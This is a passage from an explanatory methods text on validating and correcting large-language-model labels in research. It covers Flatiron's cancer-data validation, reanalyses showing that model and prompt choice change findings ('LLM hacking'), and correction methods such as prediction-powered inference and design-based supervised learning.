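Reviewing only the disagreements biases the evaluation in the model's favor, though. Reviewers can find that an apparent model error was correct, but they don't see cases where the model and the first coder made the same mistake.

Human labels are also a poor benchmark if the coders saw the model's suggestions first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT's measured performance was 0.32 higher on average when the reference labels came from crowd workers who had seen its answers than when they came from workers who hadn't. A researcher who validates a model against labels from coders who saw its suggestions is partly comparing the model with itself.

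### Accuracy across many tasks

Asirvatham and colleagues also tested GPT models on more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks from over 300 human-labelled datasets, with up to 200 texts per task. The best models had a median accuracy of 0.85, which is impressive given that nobody had adapted them to any of the tasks. But accuracy was below roughly 0.7 on a quarter of the tasks, and around 0.5 at the tenth percentile. Some of the shortfall must be due to errors in the human labels. The models' own estimates of how hard a task was predicted their accuracy, which gives researchers some warning of poor labels. In slides from May 2026, Asirvatham and colleagues still write that "validation remains necessary".

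Their tests of directness are more reassuring. GPT models were as accurate on datasets that appeared after their training ended as on older ones, so memorised labels probably don't explain the results. To look for shortcuts, the team generated 1,000 campaign speeches for Labour politicians with no environmental content. GPT rated them 2 out of 100 for a pro-environment stance, and 94 when the speeches included a pro-environment paragraph. Its ratings for left-wing content stayed above 90 in both versions, so it wasn't inferring one view from the other. This is good evidence against one source of differential error, but models are most likely to use shortcuts on ambiguous passages, and these speeches were clear-cut. Rewording the prompt in 100 ways also made little difference to most ratings of State of the Union excerpts, but "The evidence that model and prompt choice change findings" covers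 reanalyses where such choices did matter.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, compared small classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on GPT-4 labels, using 14 classification tasks from published social science. For each task, they trained the classifiers on 1,000 texts and tested them on 1,000 others with human labels. GPT-4 had probably not been trained on the original data, which were kept in password-protected archives. BERT, one of the classifiers, had a median F1 score of 0.62 when trained on human labels and 0.59 when trained on GPT-4 labels.

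The two classifiers have similar scores but make opposite errors. The human-trained version of BERT had a median precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.54, while the GPT-trained version had 0.50 and 0.74. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of texts labeled positive for each text that is actually positive. The human-trained classifier would therefore label about 76 texts positive for every 100 that are, and the GPT-trained one about 148. These are rough estimates, since each precision and recall figure is a separate median over the 14 tasks. The classifiers' estimates of how common a topic is would differ by about a factor of two. Pangakis and Wolken themselves insist on checking GPT's labels against human ones, and warn that a classifier trained on GPT's labels would magnify any bias in them.

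### Flatiron's validation framework

The most developed case for direct use in medicine comes from Flatiron. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, set out its framework, called VALID, which has three parts:

1. **Accuracy by variable.** Flatiron compares the model's labels with those of expert abstractors, trained people who read patient charts and record facts from them.
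2. **Consistency checks.** Software looks for values that are implausible or contradict each other.
3. **Replication.** Analysts rerun a known analysis on the model's data and compare the result with one from human-abstracted data or an outside source.

*Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (Cohen, 2025) explains why Flatiron uses all three. A date a few days off may barely affect a variable's accuracy but can put events in the wrong order. Data that pass the first two parts may still give a wrong answer, because accuracy can differ between drugs or patient groups, and small errors in several variables can add up. Cohen, who leads oncology research at Flatiron, concedes much of what critics of direct use argue.

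*Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) describes how Flatiron applied the framework to cancer progression in 14 types of cancer, using a Claude model from Anthropic to find progression events and their dates in patient records. Flatiron had a set of charts abstracted twice, used one set of human labels as the reference, and scored both the model and the other set against it. A gap of, for example, five points between the model and an expert is easier to interpret than a sensitivity of 80% on its own.

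Flatiron Health (2025) reports that the model's F1 scores were similar to the abstractors', though it doesn't give the scores, and that the two sets of labels gave nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse. Borfitz (2025), in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, reports weaker results for melanoma, endometrial cancer and the main form of liver cancer. The model had trouble telling early progression from the tests that lead to a first diagnosis of advanced disease. Cohen told Borfitz that cases that are hard for people tend to be hard for the model too. This is understandable, since both follow Flatiron's guidelines, but it means the model and both abstractors may make some of the same errors, which this design can't detect.

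The 2026 prostate cancer study is much larger. Ward, Qian and colleagues, in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, evaluated data on 373,524 US patients, using test sets of 349 to 500 patients whose charts two people had abstracted. The model's F1 scores were about 2 points below the abstractors' for the first diagnosis and for the diagnosis of metastatic (spreading) cancer, both including dates. They were half a point below for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy*, reported similar gaps for 13,901 UK patients in November 2026. Both teams then compared median survival in model-derived and human-abstracted data:

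| Patients treated with | Model-derived, months (95% interval) | Human-abstracted, months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone-pathway inhibitors, US | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| PARP inhibitors, US | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
| Hormone-pathway inhibitors, UK | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| Taxane chemotherapy, UK | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

These are close matches. Lhoste and colleagues also compared their data with national cancer registry figures for England or the wider UK. The registry is a useful check because it doesn't rely on Flatiron's abstractors. In the model's data, 18.6% of patients diagnosed in 2021 already had metastatic cancer, compared with 16.4% in the registry.

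*High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* (Hankinson, 2026) calls the US survival results "clinically interchangeable" and recommends the data to drug companies for regulatory submissions and treatment comparisons. That goes too far. If the two US datasets were independent samples, the 0.9-month gap in the first row would be about 2.1 times its standard error, so it may well not be due to chance. It could come from misread notes or from differences in which patients each dataset includes. A month hardly matters for a general description of survival, but it could matter for an external control arm, a group of past patients who stand in for a trial's comparison group. If the data overstate these patients' survival by a month, the new drug will look a month worse than it is. Flatiron's staff ran these evaluations, and the company has a commercial interest in the results.

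Results were worse in an outside test. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, gave five models the records of 5,939 patients at a North Carolina health system. The best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had F1 scores of around 0.8 for variables such as cancer stage. They got about 55% of diagnosis and treatment dates exactly right, and about 85% to within 30 days. Fuchs and colleagues used general instructions, without Flatiron's years of refinement. They also treated the hospital's cancer registry as the truth, so nobody knows what a second human would have scored. But most researchers who give a model written instructions work more like Fuchs and colleagues than like Flatiron.

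### What a replication supports

A successful replication supports only the analysis that the team reran, for that population and that version of the model. Each survival figure above describes patients on one type of treatment, so none of them tests a comparison between two drugs or a regression that adjusts for the stage of the cancer. Errors can also cancel out in one analysis and not in another. If a model dates half of all progressions a month early and the other half a month late, median progression-free survival may barely change, but a study of whether patients switched drugs before or after progression could be badly wrong. Good accuracy scores don't give a later user enough information to correct a survival model either, as "How errors travel when datasets and papers are reused" explains.

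This creates a problem for the argument from cost. Models are most valuable for questions that nobody could afford to study by hand, and those questions have no human-coded analysis to replicate. For example, Asirvatham and colleagues used GPT to build a dataset of 37,000 technologies from Wikipedia article titles, with dates of invention and adoption. No comparable dataset existed. Researchers can still have experts check a sample of records, or compare the results with an outside source, but they can't show that the full analysis would give the same result with human labels.

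### When direct use is defensible

Some differences are too large for label errors to explain. In the technology data, the typical delay between invention and wide adoption appears to have fallen from about 50 years to about 5. Misdating inventions by a few years could not produce a change that big. (The dataset includes only technologies that are already widely adopted, so recent ones can't have long delays, but better labels wouldn't fix that selection problem.) A researcher can use a validation sample to estimate how large a gap the errors could create. Suppose the sample shows that a model's sensitivity differs between two groups by at most 5 points and its specificity by at most 2. If both groups had a true risk of 20%, the errors could create a gap of at most 2.6 points. A recorded gap of 15 points would then have to reflect some real difference, although its size would still be uncertain.

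Model labels can be used directly for descriptions that tolerate some error. In Asirvatham and colleagues' toxicity ratings, which run from 0 to 100, one political forum on Reddit averaged 82 and a Pokémon trading forum averaged below 1. The gap is large enough to conclude, without correcting the ratings, that the political forum is more hostile. The UK cancer data are also accurate enough to show that roughly one patient in six has metastatic disease at diagnosis. They would be a poor basis for claiming that the share had risen by two points, because they already differ from the registry by that much.

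Most regressions need the model's errors to be **small and unrelated to the other variables**, which is the hardest condition to demonstrate. Ward and colleagues' largest test set had 500 patients. Even if all 500 had the event, with half on each of two drugs, and the model caught 90% of the events, the difference in sensitivity between the drugs would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction. An overall F1 score close to a human's does not measure that difference. A researcher with enough checked records to measure it can also use them to correct the estimate, instead of assuming that the errors are harmless.

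## The evidence that model and prompt choice change findings

Critics of direct use reply that no accuracy figure can show that a model's errors are unrelated to the other variables in an analysis. Ludwig and colleagues argue this mathematically for any imperfect model. They and others have rerun analyses with the same data and statistical methods but a different model or prompt, and the findings often changed.

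### Why small errors can still mislead

A researcher usually knows something general about a model's quality, such as a high score on a benchmark. Ludwig and colleagues consider a much stronger guarantee, that every numerical score the model gives a text lies within a distance $\delta$ of the score the trusted procedure would give. They ask whether this guarantee would make the scores safe to use in any analysis.

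The guarantee would at least limit the effect of the model's errors. If a model rates the hostility of speeches from 0 to 100 and is never more than 2 points off, its average for any group of speeches is off by at most 2 points, and the gap between two groups by at most 4. Regression coefficients come from solving an equation that averages a term over all the records. If a one-unit change in a record's label changes its term by at most $\bar{G}$, label errors of at most $\delta$ can shift that average by at most $\bar{G}\delta$.

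But the errors could still fall anywhere. A model that scores every speech by one party 2 points too high and every speech by the other 2 points too low meets the guarantee, yet it creates a 4-point gap between equally hostile parties. The proof by Ludwig and colleagues works in the same way. For any analysis that depends on the labels and any $\delta$ above zero, they construct a model that stays within $\delta$ of the truth but whose errors all push the equation in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling. Only a model that reproduces the trusted procedure exactly is therefore safe for every analysis.

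A wrong yes-or-no label is always off by one, so limiting the size of each error doesn't help, but an accuracy figure limits the number of errors. If a model is 95% accurate and two groups are equally large, the errors can move the gap between their rates by up to 10 points. If one group makes up only 5% of the records, all the errors could be in that group, and its recorded rate could be almost anything. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study, which is true for small groups but too pessimistic for two equal ones.

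This worst-case argument shows that a harmful pattern of errors is possible, not that real models have one. It applies equally to research assistants whose labels differ from an expert's. Ludwig and colleagues think models deserve more suspicion because their errors are harder to predict than a person's. For example, they cite a model that could reliably solve (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Current models are very unlikely to make that mistake, so better evidence comes from studies that put real models' labels into real regressions.

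### Headlines and bills

Ludwig and colleagues varied the model and prompt used to label 2019 headlines about publicly traded companies. They asked five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, whether each headline was good, bad or neutral news for the company. Each model received nine prompts, which differed in the reply format they requested, whether they gave the model a persona such as "expert in finance", and whether they told it to think carefully. The team then used the labels to predict each company's stock return over the next one, five and ten days.

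The coefficient for a positive label on ten-day returns ranged from −1.6 to 1.2 across the middle 90% of combinations of model and prompt. The average ten-day return in the sample was only 0.59. Two researchers using the same headlines and equally sensible prompts could therefore get opposite estimates of whether good news raises or lowers a share price. Nobody labelled these headlines by hand, so it is unclear which combination was most accurate.

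Some of this variation may come from the design of the regression rather than from how the models read the headlines. The regression includes each model's rating of how big the news is and lets the effect of the label depend on that rating. The coefficient on a positive label therefore probably describes good news of zero importance, which hardly exists. That might explain why the typical combination shows prices falling the day after good news and rising the day after bad news. Models that use the rating scale differently could get different coefficients even if they labeled the same headlines positive.

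The second test is easier to interpret. The team had four OpenAI models sort 10,000 bills from the US Congress by policy topic, again with varied prompts. The team then compared the topics of different kinds of bills. The table gives four of the 15 comparisons, in percentage points.

| Difference in the share of bills | Median | Middle 90% of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Health: Democratic sponsors minus others | 1.4 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
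| Public lands and water: Senate minus House | 3.2 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| Defense: Senate minus House | −0.6 | −1.9 to −0.3 |
| Government operations: Democratic sponsors minus others | −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.3 |

The last row is the only one of the 15 in which this range crosses zero. The sizes of the estimates are much less stable than their signs, and the health estimate varies by a factor of five. A researcher could use any of these models to find out which chamber introduces more bills on public lands, but should be careful about using one to estimate how many more. Trained human annotators have also labeled the Congressional bills. In Ludwig and colleagues' simulations, the 95% interval from uncorrected GPT-4o labels contained the human-based value 92% of the time in a typical analysis, but less than 64% of the time in the worst 5% of analyses.

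### Similar accuracy, different findings

Yang and Wang argue that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model, though researchers often use it. In their simulated antibiotic study, where the true coefficient was 1.0, annotators with accuracies of 93.6% and 93.8% gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. An annotator that was only 85% accurate, but made its mistakes at random, gave a closer estimate of 0.62.

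Yang and Wang chose those error rates for illustration, so they also checked whether real models with similar scores make different mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. The maximum possible disagreement shrinks as models improve, since two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of questions. But disagreement on 10% of questions can still change a regression if it falls mostly in one group.

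They then reran two published studies with labels from eight models. The first was a 2021 trial by Kim and colleagues of a reading programme for 5,494 first- and second-grade students in 30 US schools. Trained raters had scored the children's argumentative essays, and the programme raised the scores on social studies essays by 0.44. With the models' scores, the estimated effect was always positive and statistically significant, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. For science essays, the range was 0.11 to 0.22.

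The model that agreed best with the human raters did not come closest to their estimate of the effect. The scores from gpt-oss-120B had a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores but gave a fairly modest effect, while those from Gemma-3-27B had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest. Yang and Wang suggest that a model can agree well with raters overall and still score essays from the treatment group too low. Random scoring errors may also shrink the effect. If effects are measured in standard deviations, scores that have a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, and errors unrelated to the programme, would reduce the human estimate of 0.44 to about 0.32. All eight models gave a positive effect, so a researcher who tried them all might have called the result robust, even though every estimate was below the human one.

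The second study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), examined economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. They had crowd workers label who each news item credited or blamed, and found that good news was more likely than bad news to be attributed to Russian officials, by about 24 percentage points. Two of the gpt-oss models reproduced this. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B found the opposite, that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news than credited with good.

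This is the most dramatic reversal in the paper, but it is weak evidence against using accurate models. The eight models and the crowd workers disagreed with one another on 29% to 66% of the items. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on 50%, as often as two random guessers would on a yes-or-no question, so they can't both be accurate. The models probably disagreed because "attributed to Russian officials" is vague and they applied different definitions. A validation sample would have exposed the problem before anyone ran a regression. The test also included only models that researchers can download and run themselves, which excluded the strongest commercial models.

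### How often the conclusion changes

Two reanalyses are too few to establish how common such changes are. Baumann and colleagues tested far more cases and introduced the term *LLM hacking* for wrong conclusions that result from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings. They named it after *p-hacking*, the practice of trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. They use the term for deliberate misconduct and also for mistakes by honest researchers who happen to pick a bad combination.

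The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left- or right-wing. Eighteen models, ranging from 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. One might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and another with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, then compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance level.

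A *Type I error* is a significant difference that the human labels don't show, a *Type II error* is a failure to find one that they do show, and a *Type S error* is a significant difference in the opposite direction from the human labels. The overall risk is the average of the Type I rate where the human labels showed no significant difference and the combined Type II and Type S rate where they did.

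| Source of labels | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The strongest models therefore led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest did barely better than random labels. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the Llama models' risk by about 14 points, but going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only another 5.

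The false-positive rates in the Type I column are the most worrying. Non-differential errors, which follow the same pattern in both groups, would leave the rate near 5%. Random labels have errors of this kind and a rate of 8%. GPT-4o's rate of 26% suggests that it often made more mistakes, or different ones, in one group than in the other. The choice of hypotheses may have contributed, because about half of them compare texts that contain a keyword, such as "economy", with texts that don't, and a model may respond to the keyword itself. Other comparisons, such as those between male and female authors, might be less prone to this problem.

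Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, it often got the size wrong, which Baumann and colleagues call a *Type M error*. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of them were within 10% of the human-based value.

The risk varied widely between tasks. For some models it was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for classifying ideology. With GPT-4o, it was 18% for the politeness of Wikipedia comments and 49% for the political slant of news articles. High agreement among human annotators did not predict a low risk.

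Results were more reliable when differences were larger, and least reliable near the significance threshold. When the p-value from human labels was just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive up to 70% of the time. Researchers who skip human labeling don't have that p-value, but errors also peaked where the p-value from the models' labels was near 0.05, so a borderline result is a useful warning. Even very small p-values didn't rule out a wrong conclusion, as one would expect if some errors differ between groups.

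Better labels reduced the risk but did not remove it. On one task with 489 essays, some combinations had an F1 score of 93% and a risk of 50%. This F1 score is an average that gives more weight to common categories, so it can stay high while a model misses much of a rare one. All the features of an analysis that Baumann and colleagues measured explained only 15% of the variation in errors, and the F1 score accounted for less than a tenth of that 15%. Detailed prompts carried somewhat less risk than brief ones, as did prompts with examples compared with those without. These choices accounted for almost none of the variation, although rewording a prompt can still change an individual result.

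### Choosing a result on purpose

A dishonest researcher could use this variation to get a preferred answer. Baumann and colleagues found that when the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Choosing the right combination could also hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, it could create or hide a difference in nearly 70% of cases.

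These figures depend partly on the number of attempts. With 18 models and at least five prompts, a researcher has about 90 chances to get the desired result. If there were no real effect, 90 independent tests would still produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Models add a new danger because each attempt is so cheap. A researcher could also manipulate human coding by rewriting the instructions until the coders gave the desired answer, but would have to pay them each time. Readers of the published paper would see only one reasonable model and prompt, and could rerun them and get the same result.

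Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) instead propose that researchers register the full analysis and then run it on the next suitable model to be released, which they can't have tried beforehand. Among the models Thomas and colleagues tracked, the median wait would have been about ten days. Waiting for a new model should make it much harder to pick a convenient combination of model and prompt, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the old and new models share.

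### Are these error rates too high?

Most of these comparisons treat human-based results as the truth, so a model that labeled a text more accurately than the annotators would be counted as wrong. Baumann and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping texts on which annotators disagreed, though many of their tasks had only one annotator per text. Dropping those texts probably also made the tasks easier than those in real research. The differences between models don't depend on the human labels. If one model yields an effect of 0.19 and another yields 0.35 from the same essays, at least one is wrong.

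A better objection is that the significance cut-off turns small shifts into errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a missed effect, although the two estimates may be almost identical. They tested whether the human-based and model-based coefficients differed significantly from each other, and found that they did in 58% to 66% of the cases that counted as errors, depending on the model. If only those cases counted, the 31% risk would fall to very roughly 20%. But the cut-off also hides errors, because the two coefficients also differed significantly in 21% to 28% of the cases that counted as correct.

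The human-based regressions are uncertain too, since a different sample of texts might have given a different result. When Baumann and colleagues allowed for this, the overall risk stayed about the same, with more false positives and fewer missed effects. Errors large enough to change a conclusion were common with these models, but the 31% figure depends on the study's choice of tasks, hypotheses and cut-off, and isn't an estimate of the share of published findings that are wrong.

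### Newer models

The models in these studies are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest models Ludwig and colleagues used were small versions of GPT-5. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on the same texts from 18 labelling tasks that Ziems and colleagues had used to test GPT-4 in 2023. The scores below give a sense of how much has changed. They are F1 scores averaged over the categories, with human labels as the reference.

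| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best of 19 models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 25 | 18 | 93 |
| Misinformation | 50 | 27 | 84 |
| Humour | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| Political ideology | 33 | 60 | 65 |
| Stance | 33 | 76 | 76 |
| Empathy | 33 | 6 | 31 |

The huge gains in the first two rows are partly misleading. GPT-4 scored below random guessing on them, which suggests that the 2023 test often failed to get a usable answer from it. The best score rose by at most 8 points on humour, ideology and stance, where GPT-4 already did reasonably well. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at a low reasoning setting, so those could probably do somewhat better. The human labels on such tasks are also debatable, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Model choice still matters. On stance, Claude Opus 5 scored 66 and the best Gemini model scored 76, so the two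 must have labelled many of the same texts differently.

A model can agree with human labels and still lead to an incorrect regression. Thomas and colleagues come closer to testing conclusions by giving 20 models, released between August 2025 and May 2026, two questions whose answers don't depend on human coders. One question was which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The answer should be none, since the reviews predate public chatbots. The researchers varied the prompts and settings in 11 ways and counted a false finding whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

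Small choices still mattered for some of these models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 11 to 13 of them when it received them in batches of ten. The five newest models, released in April and May 2026, did better, each labelling fewer than 3% of the reviews as AI-written with every prompt and setting. That is encouraging, though a model that always answered "human" would also have stayed below 3%.

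The other question was which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half of the time, and Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding if a model chose the later day in at least 53% of cases. With 100 diaries, random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, and the models reached it in only 24% of the tests. Almost none of the results would have been statistically significant. Thomas and colleagues report that 73% of these false findings disappeared with the next model, but about as many would have disappeared by chance, since three quarters of all results were below the threshold. The diary test therefore provides little evidence of harmful errors in older or newer models.

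Neither of these 2026 studies measured how often regressions on model labels lead to wrong conclusions. The 31% from Baumann and colleagues may well be too high for the best current models, particularly on clear-cut tasks. Ludwig and colleagues' argument still applies to these models, because a model that scores 65 or 76 on a task is far from reproducing the human labels, and its score doesn't show which groups its errors fall in.

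## Correcting estimates with a validation sample

Model labels that are too unreliable to use directly can still save a researcher a lot of work. Ludwig and colleagues recommend labelling every record with a model, having an expert label a small random sample of the same records, and using the errors in that sample to correct the final estimate. The individual labels keep their errors, but the corrected estimate targets the value the researcher would have got if experts had labelled every record.

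Many researchers already have the expert labels they would need to correct their estimates. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. They found that 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, which requires human labels, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

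### Subtracting the errors

When a model labelled the outcome, the researcher can use the validation sample to estimate the bias in the uncorrected coefficient and then subtract it:

1. Regress the model's labels on the covariates, using the records that no expert has checked.
2. In the validation sample, subtract the reference label from the model's label to get each record's error, and regress the errors on the same covariates.
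3. Subtract the second set of coefficients from the first.

In the two-group example from "How misclassified data bias an estimate", both groups have a true risk of 20%, but the model's labels make group B's risk look 3 points lower than group A's. Regressing the label errors on group in a validation sample also gives a gap of about −3 points. Subtracting this from the original estimate leaves a difference of about zero.

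The regression of the errors picks up any difference between the groups, even if the researcher doesn't suspect that the model does worse in group B. This method therefore avoids the mistake of applying one overall sensitivity to both groups. To get a confidence interval, the researcher can use the bootstrap, repeating the whole calculation on many random resamples of the records to see how much the answer varies.

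Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on the Congressional bills. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, pretended that only 250 had human labels, and estimated how topics differed between sponsors or chambers. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased for every combination of model, prompt and topic, and the 95% intervals contained the value calculated from human labels about 95% of the time. Results were similar with only 125 human-labeled bills.

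Correction also makes the choice of model and prompt less risky. After correction, every combination estimates the same quantity, so a bad prompt widens the confidence interval instead of biasing the estimate. A dishonest researcher could still try dozens of prompts and report the most favorable corrected estimate, but the estimates would differ only by chance.

A cheaper method uses no expert. It treats the answers to two prompts as independent measurements and estimates the error rates from how often they disagree. Ludwig and colleagues reject this method because one model's answers to different prompts are surely correlated. If the model misses the same rash with both prompts, the answers agree and the error goes undetected.

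### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general version in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons of translation systems and give the formula for estimating a mean:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} F_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{checked}} \left(Y_j - \lambda F_j\right).$$

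Here $F_j$ is the model's label for record $j$ and $Y_j$ is the reference label. Experts have checked $L$ records and left $U$ unchecked, and $\lambda$ is a tuning weight that the researcher chooses. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula takes the average model label among the unchecked records and subtracts the average error in the checked ones. With $\lambda = 0$, it averages only the experts' labels. If the checked records are a random sample, any fixed $\lambda$ gives the right answer on average, because the formula adds the average model label from the unchecked records and subtracts the one from the checked records, with the same weight, and these two averages differ only by chance.

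Suppose each of the two groups has 10,000 records and experts check 500 in each. In group B, the experts will find about 100 events among the 500, or 20%. The model will have caught 80 of those and added 8 false positives, so it will have recorded 88 events, or 17.6%. The model's rate in the checked records is therefore 2.4 points too low, and adding 2.4 points to the 17.6% recorded for the whole group gives 20%. The table shows each method's average estimate, with the standard error in percentage points in brackets.

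| | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 20.6% (0.4) | 17.6% (0.4) | −3.0 (0.6) |
| 500 expert labels per group only | 20.0% (1.8) | 20.0% (1.8) | 0.0 (2.5) |
| PPI with $\lambda = 1$ | 20.0% (0.8) | 20.0% (1.1) | 0.0 (1.4) |

The model's labels look the most precise and give the wrong answer. Correction makes the interval for the gap about two and a half times as wide, because it now includes the uncertainty about the model's error rates. It is still much narrower than the interval from the expert labels alone. Expert labels vary a lot from patient to patient, since a fifth of them are 1 and the rest 0, whereas the model's error is 0 for about 94% of the patients in group B. An average of 500 errors is therefore more stable than an average of 500 labels. ("Whether model labels add anything to human labels" covers how large this gain is in practice.)

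The tuning weight protects against a bad model. Suppose the labels for group B came from tossing a coin. With $\lambda = 1$, PPI would still give 20% on average, but with a standard error of 2.9 points, worse than the 1.8 from ignoring the labels. The weight that minimises the standard error is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, F)}{(1 + L/U)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}.$$

For coin tosses, the covariance is zero, so the best weight is zero and PPI uses only the expert labels. For the real labels in group B, the best weight is about 0.82, which lowers the standard error only from 1.12 to 1.08 points. With the best weight, PPI is never less precise than the expert labels alone. But the researcher has to estimate the weight from the checked records, so this is only approximately true in a small sample.

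The usual confidence interval assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. This assumption can fail when experts check few records or the event is rare. Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test for their comparisons that doesn't need this assumption, though it assumes that the differences between systems are symmetric around their mean.

Subtracting average errors works when the model filled in the outcome. When it filled in a covariate, the researcher can run the regression twice in the validation sample, once with the experts' labels and once with the model's, and correct the original estimate by the difference. In the earlier example of a harmless antibiotic, adjusting for the LLM's record of infection severity left a false effect of 8.4 points. In a validation sample, the regression with the model's severity labels would also give about 8.4 points, and the one with the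 experts' labels about zero. Subtracting the difference from the original estimate removes the false effect. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends PPI to regressions in which a model filled in any of the variables. Its bootstrap intervals also work for weighted, stratified and clustered samples, such as one in which experts check patients from a few randomly chosen hospitals.

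### Design-based supervised learning

Experts may want to check some kinds of record more often than others. *Design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) set out in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows this as long as the researcher knows each record's chance of selection. DSL replaces the outcome for every record with a *pseudo-outcome*:

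$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{g}_i\right).$$

The first term, $\hat{g}_i$, is a prediction of the expert's label. $R_i$ is 1 if an expert checked the record and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the record would be checked. An unchecked record keeps its prediction. For a checked record, DSL adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar records that nobody checked.

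In group B, each record has a 5% chance of selection, so each checked record stands for 20. Suppose the prediction is the LLM's label. A checked record with a missed event gets a pseudo-outcome of 20, and one with a false positive gets 1 − 20 = −19. These values make no sense as labels for individual patients, but they correct the total. The model recorded 1,760 events among the 10,000 patients. The 20 missed events in the validation sample add 400 and the 8 false positives subtract 160, which gives 2,000 events, or 20%. The researcher then uses the pseudo-outcomes in an ordinary regression.

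DSL can improve on the LLM's raw label by training a statistical model on the checked records to predict the expert's label from the LLM's label and other information about each record, such as the group or the length of the note. It divides the records into several parts (Egami and colleagues used five) and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no record's own expert label influences its prediction.

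A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in a large sample. A record has probability $\pi_i$ of being checked, so the correction for that record is on average $\pi_i (Y_i - \hat{g}_i)/\pi_i$, which equals the prediction's error. This holds whatever pattern the LLM's errors follow. The researcher only needs to know the probabilities and make sure none of them is zero, which is easy when the sample is drawn with a random number generator. The whole collection has to be available when the sampling starts, because expert checks of articles from 2020 don't show how the model will do on articles from 2026.

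Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 classification tasks. For one, GPT-3 labeled which of 10,000 Congressional bills were about the economy, and they ran a regression on the bills. The other 17 came from Ziems and colleagues' collection of social-science tasks, with labels from the open model Flan-UL2. For those, they estimated how common each category was, checking 100 of roughly 500 texts. The table shows five of the tasks.

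| Task | Accuracy of model | Bias without correction (points) | Coverage without correction | Coverage with DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 | 1% | 96% |
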